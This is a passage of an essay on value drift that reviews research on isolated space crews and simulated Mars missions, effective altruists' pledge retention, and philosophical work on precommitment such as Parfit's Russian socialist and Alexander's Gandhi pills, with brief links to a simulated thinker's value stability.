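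### Two simulated flights to Mars

From March to July 2009, six men spent 105 days in sealed chambers at the Institute of Biomedical Problems in Moscow, simulating a flight to Mars. The crew was two cosmonauts, a doctor and a sports physiologist from Russia, a German engineer and a French airline pilot. Sandal and colleagues gave them the questionnaire about two weeks before the start, monthly during the confinement, and eight days after it ended.

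Across the crew, achievement, benevolence and universalism became less important over time. The correlations between the average score and the date were −0.89, −0.81 and −0.85, so the declines were fairly steady, but these correlations don't measure their size. With ten values and the usual one-in-twenty significance threshold, chance alone would produce an average of 0.5 significant results, and the researchers found three. That is suggestive, though the ten scores are not independent of one another. The scores are also relative, since some of the crew's averages are negative on a questionnaire whose answers run from 1 to 6. Benevolence could therefore have fallen because another value rose.

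Food was one possible cause of the change in this crew's values. Two of the men could not tolerate parts of the fixed diet and lost a good deal of weight before the organisers changed their meals around day 45. One of them recalled, "I was hungry all the time. And angry." Hedonism rose among the men who had trouble with the food. Hunger can evidently move a value score within weeks, which bears on the earlier question of whether a model of someone's brain should include hunger. But a hungry man who thinks more about pleasure may simply want food, without any change in what he cares about for its own sake.

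The men came to see one another as more different, although the researchers had expected them to grow more alike. The researchers had been worried about groupthink, in which a close group avoids disagreement so carefully that it stops noticing its mistakes. The men blamed more of the tension in the crew on differences in hedonism, benevolence and tradition, although in interviews they described the tension as low overall. They had also split into three pairs, two of which mixed nationalities. One pair shared an emphasis on pleasure, and another shared an emphasis on tradition, conformity and benevolence.

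This is somewhat encouraging for proposals that rely on a simulated group to keep its members' values stable, since a group that notices its differences still has people who can object. But the members could still drift in the same direction. The crew's average values shifted even though the men felt they were growing apart, and six people can all become a little less benevolent while disagreeing about other things, such as who should clean the chambers.

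In *Value diversity and crew relationships during a simulated space flight to Mars*, Sandal and Bye (2015) measured the values of another crew of six every month during a later and longer simulation, which lasted 520 days. Tradition, benevolence and stimulation became less important to the crew, and self-direction became more important. The crew also attributed more and more tension to differences in benevolence. Everyone completed the mission, but several men reported low mood, a lack of energy and unusual sensitivity to sights or sounds in the last quarter.

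Two of these changes also occur in ordinary life. In the Dutch panel, stimulation fell and self-direction rose in every generation but the oldest, although over twelve years rather than seventeen months. The crew's fall in benevolence stands out because benevolence in the panel held steady or, among the youngest, rose.

### Crews in orbit

Sandal, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Personal values and crew dynamics during long duration space missions*, compared both Moscow crews with twelve cosmonauts on the International Space Station. Benevolence declined in all three groups. Self-direction rose in the two simulations but not in orbit. The self-direction finding looks fragile, because the 2011 analysis of the 105-day crew had found self-direction drifting downwards, though the correlation (−0.61) was not significant. The two analyses disagree about the direction of change in the same six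 men, so it is safer not to rely on either result.

Sandal and Smith (2024), in *Personal values among crew members during long-duration space missions*, reported on twelve people who spent four to six months on the station. Some of them may also have been in the earlier comparison. During the missions, they came to value benevolence less and power more. Other values fluctuated, and individuals differed a good deal. Yet the crew's values were stable between the measurements taken before and after the mission.

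This reversal is probably the most useful result in this literature. It fits the anchor model, in which ordinary life on the ground pulls values back. It's also possible that the crew's values never changed and that people simply answer differently in orbit. In either case, the change disappeared after the crew left orbit, although a sample of twelve is too small to rule out a modest lasting change. A simulated philosopher would never leave her setting, so its effects on her could continue for thousands of years.

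Researchers have also tried to study earlier missions by counting references to values in what astronauts have said and written. *Universal Values of Canadian Astronauts* applied this method to interviews and journals from seven Canadians. Mentions of achievement and tradition dropped during the flight and recovered later, while mentions of stimulation declined from before the flight to after it. Brcic did similar work in *Universal values, coping strategies, and motive images of astronauts*, using the accounts of 46 astronauts from the station. In a larger collection of 125 autobiographies, interviews and oral histories, astronauts expressed more concern with universalism, spirituality and social recognition after returning to Earth.

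If astronauts do come home caring more about humanity as a whole, most of them would presumably have accepted that beforehand, which would make it an endorsed change. But counts of this kind measure what people talk about, and interviewers ask returning astronauts what it was like to see the Earth from above. Their answers are likely to sound universalist whether or not their priorities have changed. The questionnaires are cruder in some ways, but at least everybody answers the same questions before and after.

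### A year in a Houston hangar

The most recent crew came out on 31 October 2026. NASA's *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* describes how Ross Elder, Ellen Ellis, James Spicer and Matthew Montgomery spent 378 days in a 3D-printed habitat of about 1,700 square feet at the Johnson Space Center. CHAPEA stands for Crew Health and Performance Exploration Analog. An earlier crew of four did the same from June 2023 to July 2024, while NASA imposed shortages and communication delays like those on Mars.

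Messages took up to 22 minutes each way, so there were no live calls. According to Texas Public Radio's *They spent more than a year inside a NASA hangar in Houston* (2026), email was the crew's only link with family and friends, and for two weeks they had no outside contact. Spicer received more than 4,000 emails over the year. The crew could get news, and he was surprised at how little he missed having it constantly. Ellis said that on most days she did not feel isolated, because she had three teammates to rely on.

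NASA says the data from these missions cover health and performance, so the evidence on values consists of remarks the crews made as they left. Ross Brockwell, the first crew's flight engineer, said in ABC News' *Crew of NASA's earthbound simulated Mars habitat emerge after a year* that the mission had shown him the importance of living sustainably. He may have come to care about something new, or he may equally have cared about it for years and learned what it involves in practice by living on a fixed stock of supplies. The second would be a change in his beliefs rather than his values. Crew members who have just come out in front of cameras and their families also have good reason to say the mission was worthwhile.

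### Changed values or a bad month

The fall in benevolence has appeared both in simulations and in orbit, so it is probably not peculiar to one crew. It is less clear whether it is value drift. In Schwartz's scheme, benevolence is concern for the people one deals with often, and for a sealed crew that means the same few colleagues every day. A crew member who is sick of those colleagues could score lower on benevolence without caring any less about his children or his friends at home. This is more likely because the questions ask how much a described person resembles the respondent, and someone who has been short with his colleagues all week may honestly answer that a helpful person is not much like him.

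Universalism, or concern for all people and nature, would be a better test, since irritation with five colleagues is no reason to care less about either. It fell in the 105-day crew, but Sandal and Bye do not list it among the changes in the much longer simulation. If confinement steadily reduced concern for distant people, the decline should have been clearer in the longer simulation.

A general loss of enthusiasm could also lower someone's rating of any value that takes energy to act on, such as helping others or seeking excitement. *Summary Results From the Assessment of Psychology in Extreme Environments* (Bell, Miller and colleagues, 2026) pooled data on 121 people in 40 isolated teams. Some spent 150 to 350 days in orbit, and others spent 45 to 240 days in simulations and similar settings on Earth. Nobody had clinically elevated depression, but positive feelings declined over time.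 Stress and negative feelings varied widely between people and depended more on particular events than on time in isolation.

To separate a change in values from a change in mood, researchers would have to measure both together and see whether the value scores still moved after allowing for mood. The Moscow researchers planned to collect the data this requires. The European Space Agency (ESA) listed mood, sleep and the stress hormone cortisol among the measures to accompany the value questionnaire. Researchers would also need to follow people for longer afterwards, because eight days after release a man may still be tired and readjusting to ordinary life.

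Antarctic stations have housed winter crews through long periods of isolation for decades, but research on these crews has dealt more with mood, sleep and adjustment than with changes in values. Sandal and colleagues cite a finding by the psychologist Sarris that expeditioners who felt they matched their station's culture were more satisfied with belonging to it. This finding concerns how well people's values suit a station and doesn't show whether the station changes them. Sandal and colleagues also mention evidence that spaceflights and polar expeditions affect people's values to some degree.

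The questionnaire results that show benevolence falling come from at most 36 people, and agencies choose such people partly for their steadiness. In the 105-day crew, two men were trained cosmonauts and two others had been candidates in Europe's astronaut selection. This crew knew their release date and could have left earlier at short notice. The longest simulation lasted about a seventh of the time in Armstrong's house and 0.014% of ten thousand years. These people's values did not collapse in that time, but it is unknown whether benevolence would have levelled off or kept falling if the isolation had continued.

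### Growing apart from the people outside

Indirect normativity requires the simulated thinker to keep caring about the people who gave her the task. The closest parallel for a crew is its relationship with mission control, the staff who monitor the crew and send it instructions.

Sandal and colleagues note that crews often express apparently irrational anger at the people they talk to outside. Researchers have interpreted this as displaced tension, since it is safer to be angry with someone outside than with a crewmate. In an earlier simulation with two confined crews, the bad feeling between them spread to the participating agencies. In other simulations, crew members talked to each other less and less, until almost all communication went through the commander and one person was completely cut off.

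The 105-day crew got on fairly well with mission control, but complained that the staff did not understand a crew's needs or explain their decisions. One man said the crew were responsible people who could do a lot "as long as we know why". For the last 35 days, the organisers added a 20-minute delay each way to communications and let the crew plan more of their own work. Most of the men welcomed this and described the atmosphere as calmer. Part of the benefit was simply that the phone less often woke those who slept in the afternoon.

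Average benevolence also fell significantly in those last weeks. Sandal and colleagues wonder whether crew members who have less contact with outsiders take their irritation out on each other. They can't tell whether the extra autonomy or the approaching end of the mission caused the drop, because the two coincided. They suggest that future simulations introduce autonomy earlier.

In *Crew Interaction in Extended Space Missions*, Vinokhodova, Gushin and colleagues (2023) studied the same relationship in orbit. Cosmonauts rated themselves and others on criteria they had chosen in advance, which the researchers treated as personal values. Confrontation with mission control correlated at 0.33 with the gap between how a cosmonaut saw himself and how he wanted to be. The correlation is moderate. Disappointment with himself may lead a cosmonaut to confront mission control, or the confrontations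 may cause the disappointment.

None of these crews abandoned its mission. The men in Moscow found mission control tiresome but finished their work, much as employees can resent head office and still want the firm to do well. Resentment could become a change of goal over a much longer period, but the records don't cover one that long.

### What agencies do about it

Agencies begin with crew selection. Experts in space psychology recommend choosing compatible people, and some researchers have suggested avoiding crews whose values conflict. Sandal and colleagues consider the evidence for this from isolated settings weak. They still think selectors should consider values, but warn that removing every source of friction might encourage groupthink. A more recent computer model, summarised in Scimex's *Who should we send to Mars?*, favoured teams with a mix of personalities. The model left out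 personality change during the mission, so it can't help with drift.

Agencies try to keep isolated crews in touch with the outside world. In the 105-day simulation, the German and the Frenchman got clips of television news every day, and the Russians got written news three times a week. Crews also look after themselves. The men on the 520-day mission organised social events and immersed themselves in work to fend off monotony. According to an investigator interviewed in *4 volunteers who lived in a Mars simulation for a year* (Adkison, 2026), the second CHAPEA crew formed a band. Ellis credited the exercise, nutrition and behavioural health specialists who supported the crew throughout.

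These measures are sensible, and crews that had them have mostly done well. But no study described here compared crews that had a particular measure with similar crews that lacked it. The crews might have stayed steady because of the emails, the band or the selection, or because most adults' values change little in a year. The monthly questionnaires have detected shifts in benevolence, but nobody has reported intervening during a mission in response to such a shift and then checking whether the score recovered.

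Bell and colleagues suggest using their common set of measures to test countermeasures in small samples. Because teams have only three to nine people, this will require pooling data from many missions and deliberately varying the support crews receive. NASA is already adapting the next CHAPEA missions to cover the Moon as well as Mars, and it could easily add a short questionnaire about values, repeated a year or two after the crew goes home.

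## People who pledged to give

The isolated crews answered questions about their values for seventeen months at most. The record for effective altruists is longer. Thousands of them have pledged to give away a tenth of their income until they retire, and people in the movement have been trying since at least 2014 to count how many keep such commitments. They have mostly counted actions rather than answers about values, so their figures are drop-out rates.

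### Early counts

In *Empirical data on value drift*, Savoie (2018) reviewed the people he had met in his first year in the effective altruism movement, about five years earlier. He included only those who had called themselves effective altruists for at least six months, had taken some real step such as running a local group, and had stayed in touch well enough for him to know what became of them. He called the more dedicated people, who gave about half their income or put altruism first in most decisions, "50% donors", and those who treated altruism as one consideration among several "10% donors". Most of those who later lapsed had been very confident that they would stay altruistic.

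Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on 'value drift'*, presented this count alongside several others. Benjamin Todd was then head of 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to people in the movement. He wanted to know how many people had, for any reason, stopped both engaging with the community and doing work its members commonly consider high-impact. The datasets measure this only approximately.

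| Group | People | Period | Counted as leaving | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savoie's 50% donors | 16 | 5 years | Clearly below their earlier level | 44% |
| Savoie's 10% donors | 22 | 5 years | Clearly below their earlier level | 64% |
| The 2011 team of the Centre for Effective Altruism | 17 | 9 years | Dropped out, in Todd's judgement | 18% |
| Everyone at the Centre's 2014 weekend retreat | 69 | 6 years | Less engaged than someone keeping a 10% pledge | 14% |
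| Speakers at the retreat | 24 | 6 years | As above | 4% |
| Staff at the retreat | 14 | 6 years | As above | 0% |
| People who took the movement's 2014 survey | About 1,500 | 4 years | Apparently missing from the 2018 survey | 40% |
| People whose career changes 80,000 Hours rated most highly | About 27 | 2 years on average | Dropped out, in the organisation's judgement | 0% |
| Members of Giving What We Can, which runs the 10% pledge | Not given | Yearly rate | The organisation's very rough estimate in 2014 | 5% a year |

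Savoie's figures look the worst, partly because he counted a reduced commitment as drift. He later guessed that about three-quarters of the lapsed 50% donors had become 10% donors. If so, only about 2 of the 16 had given up altogether.

The retreat is the most useful of the small samples because its organisers recorded in 2014 who was a speaker or a member of staff. The departure rate among everyone except the speakers was 20%. One of the 24 speakers departed, but that is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 21%, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

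The survey estimate covers far more people but doesn't track individuals over time. In 2018, 885 respondents said they had joined by 2014, which is about 60% of the number who answered the 2014 survey. Someone who was too busy for the later survey counts as having left, and someone who joined in 2012 but first answered in 2018 hides a real departure.

One reader of Todd's review pooled the samples of known size, using a model that lets each group have its own underlying rate. This gave an average drop-out rate of about 23% over five years, with a 90% interval of roughly 5% to 41%. Todd objected to combining such different groups. When the reader accounted for how engaged people were, one version of the model gave a rate of about 7% for highly engaged people and 38% for the rest, so the pooled 23% probably doesn't describe either group.

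Todd's guesses followed the same pattern. He expected about 10% of the most engaged and socially integrated people to reduce their involvement over five years, compared with about 40% of pledgers who were otherwise barely involved in the movement. He assumed that the movement would survive, and noted that it had not yet been through a major scandal.

### Ten years of donation records

Giving What We Can has since published much better data on its own members. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, analysed the share of pledgers who record any gift with the organisation in each year after they sign. For people who pledged between 2013 and 2023, the share t years after the first is close to

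P(t) = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52^t.

The estimated share of pledgers who record gifts is 59% in the first year, 44% in the second, 36% in the third and 29% after five years. It falls towards a floor of about 28%, and the gap shrinks by 48% a year. Those who keep recording gifts give about $8,500 a year on average, an amount that has stayed fairly stable in recent cohorts. In its previous evaluation, the organisation found that average giving per pledger did not fall, because larger gifts from some members made up for those who stopped.

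As in the earlier model of fast and slow leavers, the floor is not evidence that the remaining pledgers have grown more committed. Nobody knows whether the floor will last, because the data cover only ten years of a pledge meant to run about thirty-five.

Recording a gift is also voluntary, and several pledgers have said in online discussions that they kept giving for years without reporting it. Whitfield tried to find out how common this is. About 65% of those who had pledged before 2023 recorded no gifts that year. Giving What We Can surveyed a sample of them, and about a tenth replied. Of the 48 who answered the question about whether they had given to highly effective charities, 28 said they had. The researchers then followed up with people who had not replied. All six who named a figure said they had given nothing, and two others said they had given but could not say how much.

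The estimated share of pledgers who gave to highly effective charities in 2023 depends on what we assume about the people who never replied. It is about 40% if none of them gave, and about 73% if they gave as often as those who answered the first survey. The follow-up makes the lower figure more plausible, but it got very few replies. Most people who replied to it said they intended to give in future or had no income that year, so a pledger who gave nothing in 2023 may not have abandoned the pledge.

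The records can also overstate giving. Until recently, once a member entered a recurring donation, the system kept counting it until they cancelled the entry, even if they had stopped paying. A preliminary check suggested that correcting this could lower the estimate of recorded lifetime giving by 20% or more.

Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* concluded that pledgers leave faster than the organisation had previously estimated, but that those who stay give more over time. It also found much higher retention among people who had first taken a temporary trial pledge. The trial may prepare people for the lifetime pledge, or those who discover during it that they dislike giving may never sign up for life.

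The movement has meanwhile been through a scandal over the fraud committed by Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and one of its largest donors. According to Wiblin's summary of a 2026 interview with the philosopher Will MacAskill, the community is again growing by about 20% a year, and Giving What We Can has passed 10,000 pledgers. Neither figure measures retention, because a movement can grow quickly while losing many of its members, and the total includes pledgers who no longer give.

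### Why members think people drift

Jurczyk (2020) interviewed eighteen effective altruists about the reasons for value drift for an undergraduate thesis, *A Qualitative Analysis of Value Drift in EA*. Sixteen came from the movement's Facebook groups and two through referrals. All had identified with the movement for at least six months and had done something for it. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and Jurczyk looked for recurring themes instead of testing a hypothesis chosen beforehand.

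She distinguished several kinds of drift. In hierarchical drift, a person keeps the same values but ranks them differently, as when a new father still cares about strangers but puts his daughter first. In transformative drift, a person gains or loses a value. Drift can also be abstract, affecting a general value such as happiness, or concrete, affecting a particular commitment such as animal welfare. She separated all of these from what Meissner called lifestyle drift.

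Fifteen participants mentioned losing their connection with the community as a possible cause, by moving city, losing a job in the movement or falling out with its members. Twelve mentioned competing values, which for ten of them meant starting a family. Ten thought that taking part in the movement's activities helped people keep their values. Fewer mentioned burnout, but one participant said it could lead people to reject a value they repeatedly fail to live up to, because otherwise they have to keep thinking of themselves as failures.

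Only three participants said they had moved away from the movement's values, and none of them had left the movement. One blamed conflict with other members, another blamed burnout, and the third blamed burnout and moving away from a city with an active community. Participants were much more involved than the average member, so the study can't show how common any cause is. They were mostly explaining why other people leave or imagining why they might leave themselves. They also tended to think drift was more likely in people generally than in effective altruists, and least likely in themselves.

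### Leaving a movement and losing a value

A critic could accept every figure above and deny that any of them measures value drift. One commenter on Savoie's post pointed out that someone who contributes less after moving may have fewer people to work with. She had recently had a baby, and other members kept assuming that she no longer cared about doing good, though nobody asked the child's father whether he wanted to stay at home. She thought this assumption could itself cause people to withdraw, since people often hear about opportunities in the movement by word of mouth.

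Savoie agreed that changed values and changed actions are different, but said he had used "value drift" for both, partly because a change in values is likely to change actions eventually. The commenter thought actions usually change first and people then adjust their values to fit. If she is right, a lapse in behaviour is an early stage of drift in some people but not in others, and a single count doesn't separate the two groups.

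Some people also come back. One man on the Centre's 2011 team, listed in an early count as whereabouts unknown, later returned to work there. Another reader described leaving a charity job to train as a nurse practitioner. Surrounded by classmates who mostly wanted a comfortable life, the reader began to think about spending more on appearances. The reader still kept the movement's ideas in mind throughout and planned to return, but a survey taken during the course would have counted them as a drop-out.

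Staying in the movement is equally poor evidence that someone's values have lasted. One of Jurczyk's participants, who worked to help animals, sometimes felt that their reasons "have little to do with animals anymore" and came down to social pressure. This person would count as retained in every dataset in Todd's review.

The community also decides which changes count as drift. It worries about members who stop giving to strangers, but counts people who start as growth. By Savoie's definition, a member who switches from malaria nets to AI safety has not drifted. One participant expected that others might see staying with malaria as drift if the movement's leaders turned to AI. And someone who leaves after thinking hard about what she owes her ageing parents may have made a change she endorses, but it is still counted as a loss.

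Because of this objection, these figures cannot be read as rates of value drift. Measuring drift would require asking the same people the same questions about their values for years, as the Dutch panel did. Todd proposed a similar survey, which would choose its sample in advance and follow up intensively after five years to reach everyone in it.

Plans that need people to keep a promise, though, depend on what those people do. A malaria charity loses the same money whether a donor has stopped caring or lost her job. Going by the records, many such promises seem to lapse within a few years, although the people who made them were confident. An organisation with thousands of pledgers can allow for this by planning around an average. Giving What We Can expects the average pledger to give about $100,000 before retiring, even though most soon stop recording gifts. A plan that relies on one person,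 such as Christiano's simulated thinker, can't use an average in this way.

### Safeguards and their costs

In 2018, Meissner listed well over a dozen ways to reduce drift, which he called very tentative and based largely on intuition. His main suggestions include spending time with people who share one's values, making public commitments, and putting money where one can't take it back.

The evidence for social ties is the most suggestive. Speakers at the 2014 retreat rarely left, and Jurczyk's participants mentioned community more than anything else. But organisers presumably chose speakers who were already committed. By 2020, 20 of the 24 speakers worked for organisations in the movement, and people with such jobs can hardly count as dropouts under Todd's definition.

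Public pledges are harder to judge, because nobody has compared pledgers with equally keen people who didn't pledge. The nearest evidence comes from asking donors what they would have given otherwise. Whitfield used their answers to estimate that about a third of pledge donations would not have happened without Giving What We Can, but warned that people find such questions very hard to answer. Meissner mentioned that the outward obligation of a pledge may weaken a person's inner motivation.

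Making a gift irrevocable protects the money already given from a later change in the donor's values, almost by definition. Savoie recommended donor-advised funds and automatic deductions from salary, though an employee can cancel a deduction. A deduction can go straight to a working charity, but money may sit in a donor-advised fund because no rule sets how fast the fund must pay it out. InvestmentNews' *Gates and Buffett's Giving Pledge is 15 years old* describes a report on the billionaires who first promised to give away most of their wealth. Of the $201 billion they had given, 79% went to private foundations, which can hold the money indefinitely.

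All three safeguards also hinder people who have good reasons to change. One pledger concluded that he could do more good through unusual one-off gifts than through registered charities. He could not have made those gifts with money in a donor-advised fund. A circle of like-minded friends may never hear the best case against its views. Jurczyk thought that seeing only other effective altruists would be "borderline cult-like" and preferred friends who care about doing good in any form.

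She also cited a study by the psychologists Anne Colby and William Damon of 23 people with extraordinary moral commitment. These people kept the general aim of helping others while repeatedly changing their minds about how to do it. This suggests protecting the aim and leaving the method open. But Colby and Damon chose people whose commitment had lasted, so they could not tell whether equally open-minded people had given up.

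### Acting now or in eight years

The alternative to Savoie's plan of preparing for eight years is to take a junior charity job now and do some good from the first year.

Suppose a career lasts forty years and each year in the junior job does one unit of good. Without drop-out, the direct route produces 40 units. The delayed route has only 32 useful years, so each must produce 1.25 units to match it. Drop-out raises this figure, because anyone who leaves during the eight-year delay has not yet done any good. The table weights each year's work by the chance that the person is still committed, on the assumption that both routes lose people at the same rate.

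| Assumed drop-out | Still committed after 8 years | Units a year needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.25 |
| Todd's example for the most engaged | 86% | 1.3 |
| The pooled 23% every five years | 66% | 1.6 |
| Savoie's whole sample, 55% every five years | 28% | 3.6 |
| The fall in pledgers' recorded gifts | 47% | 1.3 |

The timing of drop-out matters as much as the total. In the last row, more than half the pledgers have stopped by the eighth year, yet waiting loses little. This is because nearly all of them stop within the first few years, so they would have done little good on either route, and because in the model those who remain never leave. If people left at a steady rate and 47% remained after eight years, the required output would be 2.2 units.

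The preparation itself may cause people to leave, as it nearly did with the nurse. If training in an unsympathetic setting doubled the yearly loss for those eight years, the requirement under the pooled estimate would rise from 1.6 units to about 2.5. Savoie therefore advised people to do some good while building skills, or to choose skills that are mainly useful for altruistic work, for example by taking a degree in development economics instead of general economics.

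Todd drew nearly the opposite lesson for the most engaged members. If about 70% of them stay for a whole career, much of their impact will come more than fifteen years from now, and long preparation can be worthwhile. But it is hard to know which group one belongs to. Jurczyk advised people to assume they are more likely to drift than they think, which seems wise given how confident Savoie's lapsed friends had been.

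The same arithmetic applies to someone who saves money to give later. At an assumed return of 5% a year, her savings grow by 48% in eight years. If there is a 66% chance that she still wants to give them away, her expected gift is about 97% of what she could have given at the start. In a donor-advised fund with the same return and no fees, 148% of the original amount would remain available for charity.

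## Binding a later self

A donor who expects to choose differently later can put her savings into a donor-advised fund, which limits what her older self can do with the money. This is called precommitment. It raises the practical question of whether she can make the limit hold, and philosophers disagree about whether she has any moral right to impose it.

In *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling described when people want to limit their own later choices. A person knows he will later act on preferences he does not have now, and he would choose differently if he could decide in advance and rule out a change of mind. Schelling's examples include panic, stage fright and binge spending.

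In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) gives a milder example. At one o'clock he would like to spend five minutes on social media. He would rather spend none than thirty, but he knows that once he logs on he will want thirty. After logging off, he will return to his original preferences. If he cannot bind himself, he should stay off altogether, which gets him his second choice. An app that cuts him off after five minutes gets him his first choice, minus its cost.

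The app seems harmless because he wants the same thing before and after the lapse and disagrees only during it. Binding a later self is harder to arrange, and to justify, when the change in values lasts.

### Gandhi and the pills

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander (2012) imagines Gandhi refusing a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi then gets an offer of the same sum for a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because the money could save lives and a man with 99% of Gandhi's reluctance is still a pacifist. After each pill, he gets the same offer.

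Suppose that the original Gandhi is willing to go down to 95%, the lowest level at which he can be sure of still pursuing his ideals. He plans to take five pills and stop. But the man who decides about the sixth pill is the Gandhi at 95%, who minds murder slightly less. Alexander supposes that every Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5% more murderous than he already is, but no more. If each pill removes one percentage point, the plans go like this:

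| Reluctance of the Gandhi who decides | Where he plans to stop | Total earned by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | $5 million |
| 95% | 90% | $10 million |
| 90% | 85% | $15 million |
| 50% | 45% | $55 million |
| 5% | 0% | $100 million |

Each Gandhi makes a plan that is modest by his own standards, and none of them decides to go from 100% to 0%. Like Armstrong's seven selves, each Gandhi approves of the next.

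If the original Gandhi foresees this and has no way to bind himself, he should refuse even the first pill, just as Pettigrew should stay off social media. That seems a waste, since the first five pills would barely change him. Alexander's solution is a "Schelling fence". A Schelling point, in his usage, is an arbitrary point that people treat as a special dividing line, and it becomes a fence when someone credibly commits to defending it. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he doesn't trust his oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend and ask the friend to destroy them if Gandhi takes a sixth.

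The Gandhi at 95% would still like to continue, and would happily build a new fence at 90%. But he would now lose his possessions if he took a sixth pill, so he stops with $5 million. For this to work, he must still value his possessions more than the next million after taking five pills. The friend must also not take pills himself or accept a share of the money.

Alexander describes the same slide in an evening spent playing a computer game. He wants to stop at midnight, but at midnight another ten minutes of play seems worth more than ten minutes of sleep, and at 12:10 it does again. If he settles on midnight early in the evening, he can see the choice as stopping then or probably playing all night. Nobody is holding his possessions, so this fence works only if he believes that he wouldn't stop at any later point either. If he trusts himself to make a new resolution at 12:10, he has less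 reason to keep the first one.

### How one decision changes attitudes to the next

Gandhi's pills change him chemically, but making a decision can also change how people see the next one. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2002), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh defines a slippery slope as any case in which decision A, which you might like, materially raises the chance that others will later make decision B, which you oppose. Volokh had voters, legislators and judges in mind, but someone who expects her values to change is in a similar position towards her later self.

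People often treat the existence of a law as evidence that it is right. Someone who knows little about drugs, but thinks Congress is right about 70% of the time, can reasonably infer from the ban on peyote that it is probably dangerous. People do the same with moral questions. The US Supreme Court once ruled that the police did not need a warrant to record the numbers a person dialled. About twenty years later, after the attacks of September 2001, Congress debated similar tracking of internet use. Most people on both sides took the telephone ruling for granted and argued only about how far the internet resembled a telephone. They had also forgotten that the Court relied partly on what telephone customers know about their bills, and that this reasoning did not carry over to the internet.

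A first step can also make a second step seem moderate. Volokh cites an experiment in which half the participants chose a mid-range camera over a cheap one. When the experimenters added an expensive camera, 72% chose the mid-range one. In the same way, once a country has banned small, cheap handguns, a ban on all handguns becomes the middle option between the present law and a ban on every firearm.

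Volokh warns that even a principled line between A and B will hold only if other people later draw it in the same place. Judges sometimes refuse to create an exception with an arbitrary boundary because their successors might accept the exception but not its boundary. Alexander's fences have the same weakness. Five pills is an arbitrary limit, and the Gandhi at 95% has no reason of his own to prefer it to ten, so the penalty is nearly all that keeps him to it.

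A reliable limit makes compromise safer. Volokh suggests that a secure constitutional right to own guns, or to have an abortion, can free people to vote for small restrictions, because they worry less that a ban will follow. Similarly, Gandhi can take the first five pills because his arrangement with his friend makes him less worried that he will go on to take more.

Some slippery slopes are worth going down. A limited market in human organs might teach its opponents that such markets do little harm, or it might dull their sense of what is wrong with them. Volokh observes that what some people call learning, others call desensitisation. He thinks someone who opposes a later step can still support the first one if she has reason to doubt her view of the later step and is fairly confident that any experience that persuades other people will persuade her too. When the choice concerns only her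 own future, the second condition is easy to meet, because she will have the experience herself. She still has to decide how much she doubts her present values, which is hard when she is using those same values to judge.

### The Russian and his wife

The philosopher Derek Parfit invented the best-known example of someone who binds his later self without doubting his present values. In *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973), a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he begs her. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should think of him as having ceased to exist and of her husband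 as only his later self. Years later his ideals have faded, and he asks for her consent to revoke the document.

Parfit compares this with a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes. Most people think the friend should refuse even when the smoker begs, because addiction clouds his judgement. Extreme pain can cloud judgement too, and so can the kind of temptation that led Odysseus to have himself tied to the mast. But the middle-aged Russian is calm and has changed his mind. Most people think that someone of sound mind can always release another person from a promise made to him, which would leave the wife free to consent.

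To explain why the wife might still feel bound by her promise, Parfit appeals to the view that a person's survival consists in psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character, which can be stronger or weaker. Historians similarly divide a nation's past where its connections weaken, as between Anglo-Saxon and medieval England. If the landowner has only weak connections to the young socialist, the wife may reasonably think of them as two successive selves. She made her promise to the earlier self, who no longer exists to release her, just as a dead friend can't release us from a promise to look after his children.

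Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, used this argument against the young man. Parfit also held that a promise can bind only the self who makes it. If the landowner is a different self, the young man has signed away somebody else's inheritance. Beck thought the young man was entitled to give away only land he would inherit while still the same self, in which case nobody would ask to revoke the gift.

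The wife has changed as well, since Beck supposes that twenty years have passed, long enough on Parfit's own account for psychological connections to weaken considerably. She may then be a later self too, with little or no obligation to keep her earlier self's promise. If the changes are only partial, she keeps some of her obligation and her husband keeps some of his power to release her, because she made her promise to the whole man and not only to the socialist in him. Beck adds that if a change of self is like a death, her marriage vows have lapsed and she is a widow, whereas the document requires the consent of a wife.

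This objection seems right. Someone who uses the idea of successive selves to free the wife from her husband's later wishes cannot ignore how it affects her own promise. Parfit (1984) also conceded that talk of successive selves suits only sharp breaks, not a gradual weakening of connections. Ideals usually fade over years, and the wife could not name the day the landowner replaced her husband.

A simpler defence of the young Russian is that people may give away what they own. A woman who gives her savings to charity at thirty leaves her older self poorer without wronging her. But the Russian does not yet own the estates, so this defence is weaker for him. He might add that the peasants have a better claim to the land than any landlord. That may be true, but then the wife should refuse her older husband because of the peasants' claim, whatever he wanted when he was young. Suppose a young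 conservative, afraid of turning socialist, had tied up the land to keep it from the peasants. Many people who admire Parfit's Russian would want that man's wife to break her promise.

Earlier decisions still deserve some respect. Nefsky and Tenenbaum, in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, describe someone who decides at breakfast to have a burrito for lunch and simply buys one at noon. Philosophers have asked how she can act autonomously at noon if her breakfast self made the choice. *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy, and the Division of Deliberative Labor* answers that people normally treat an earlier self as an expert who has already done the thinking. Her decision gives her a reason to act without reopening the question, though later considerations can defeat that reason. The landowner could accept all this and reply that he has reopened the question for good reasons.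 A rule that he must always follow his earlier plan would go too far. As Pettigrew points out, someone who adopted a lifelong plan under such a rule could never again act on a new preference.

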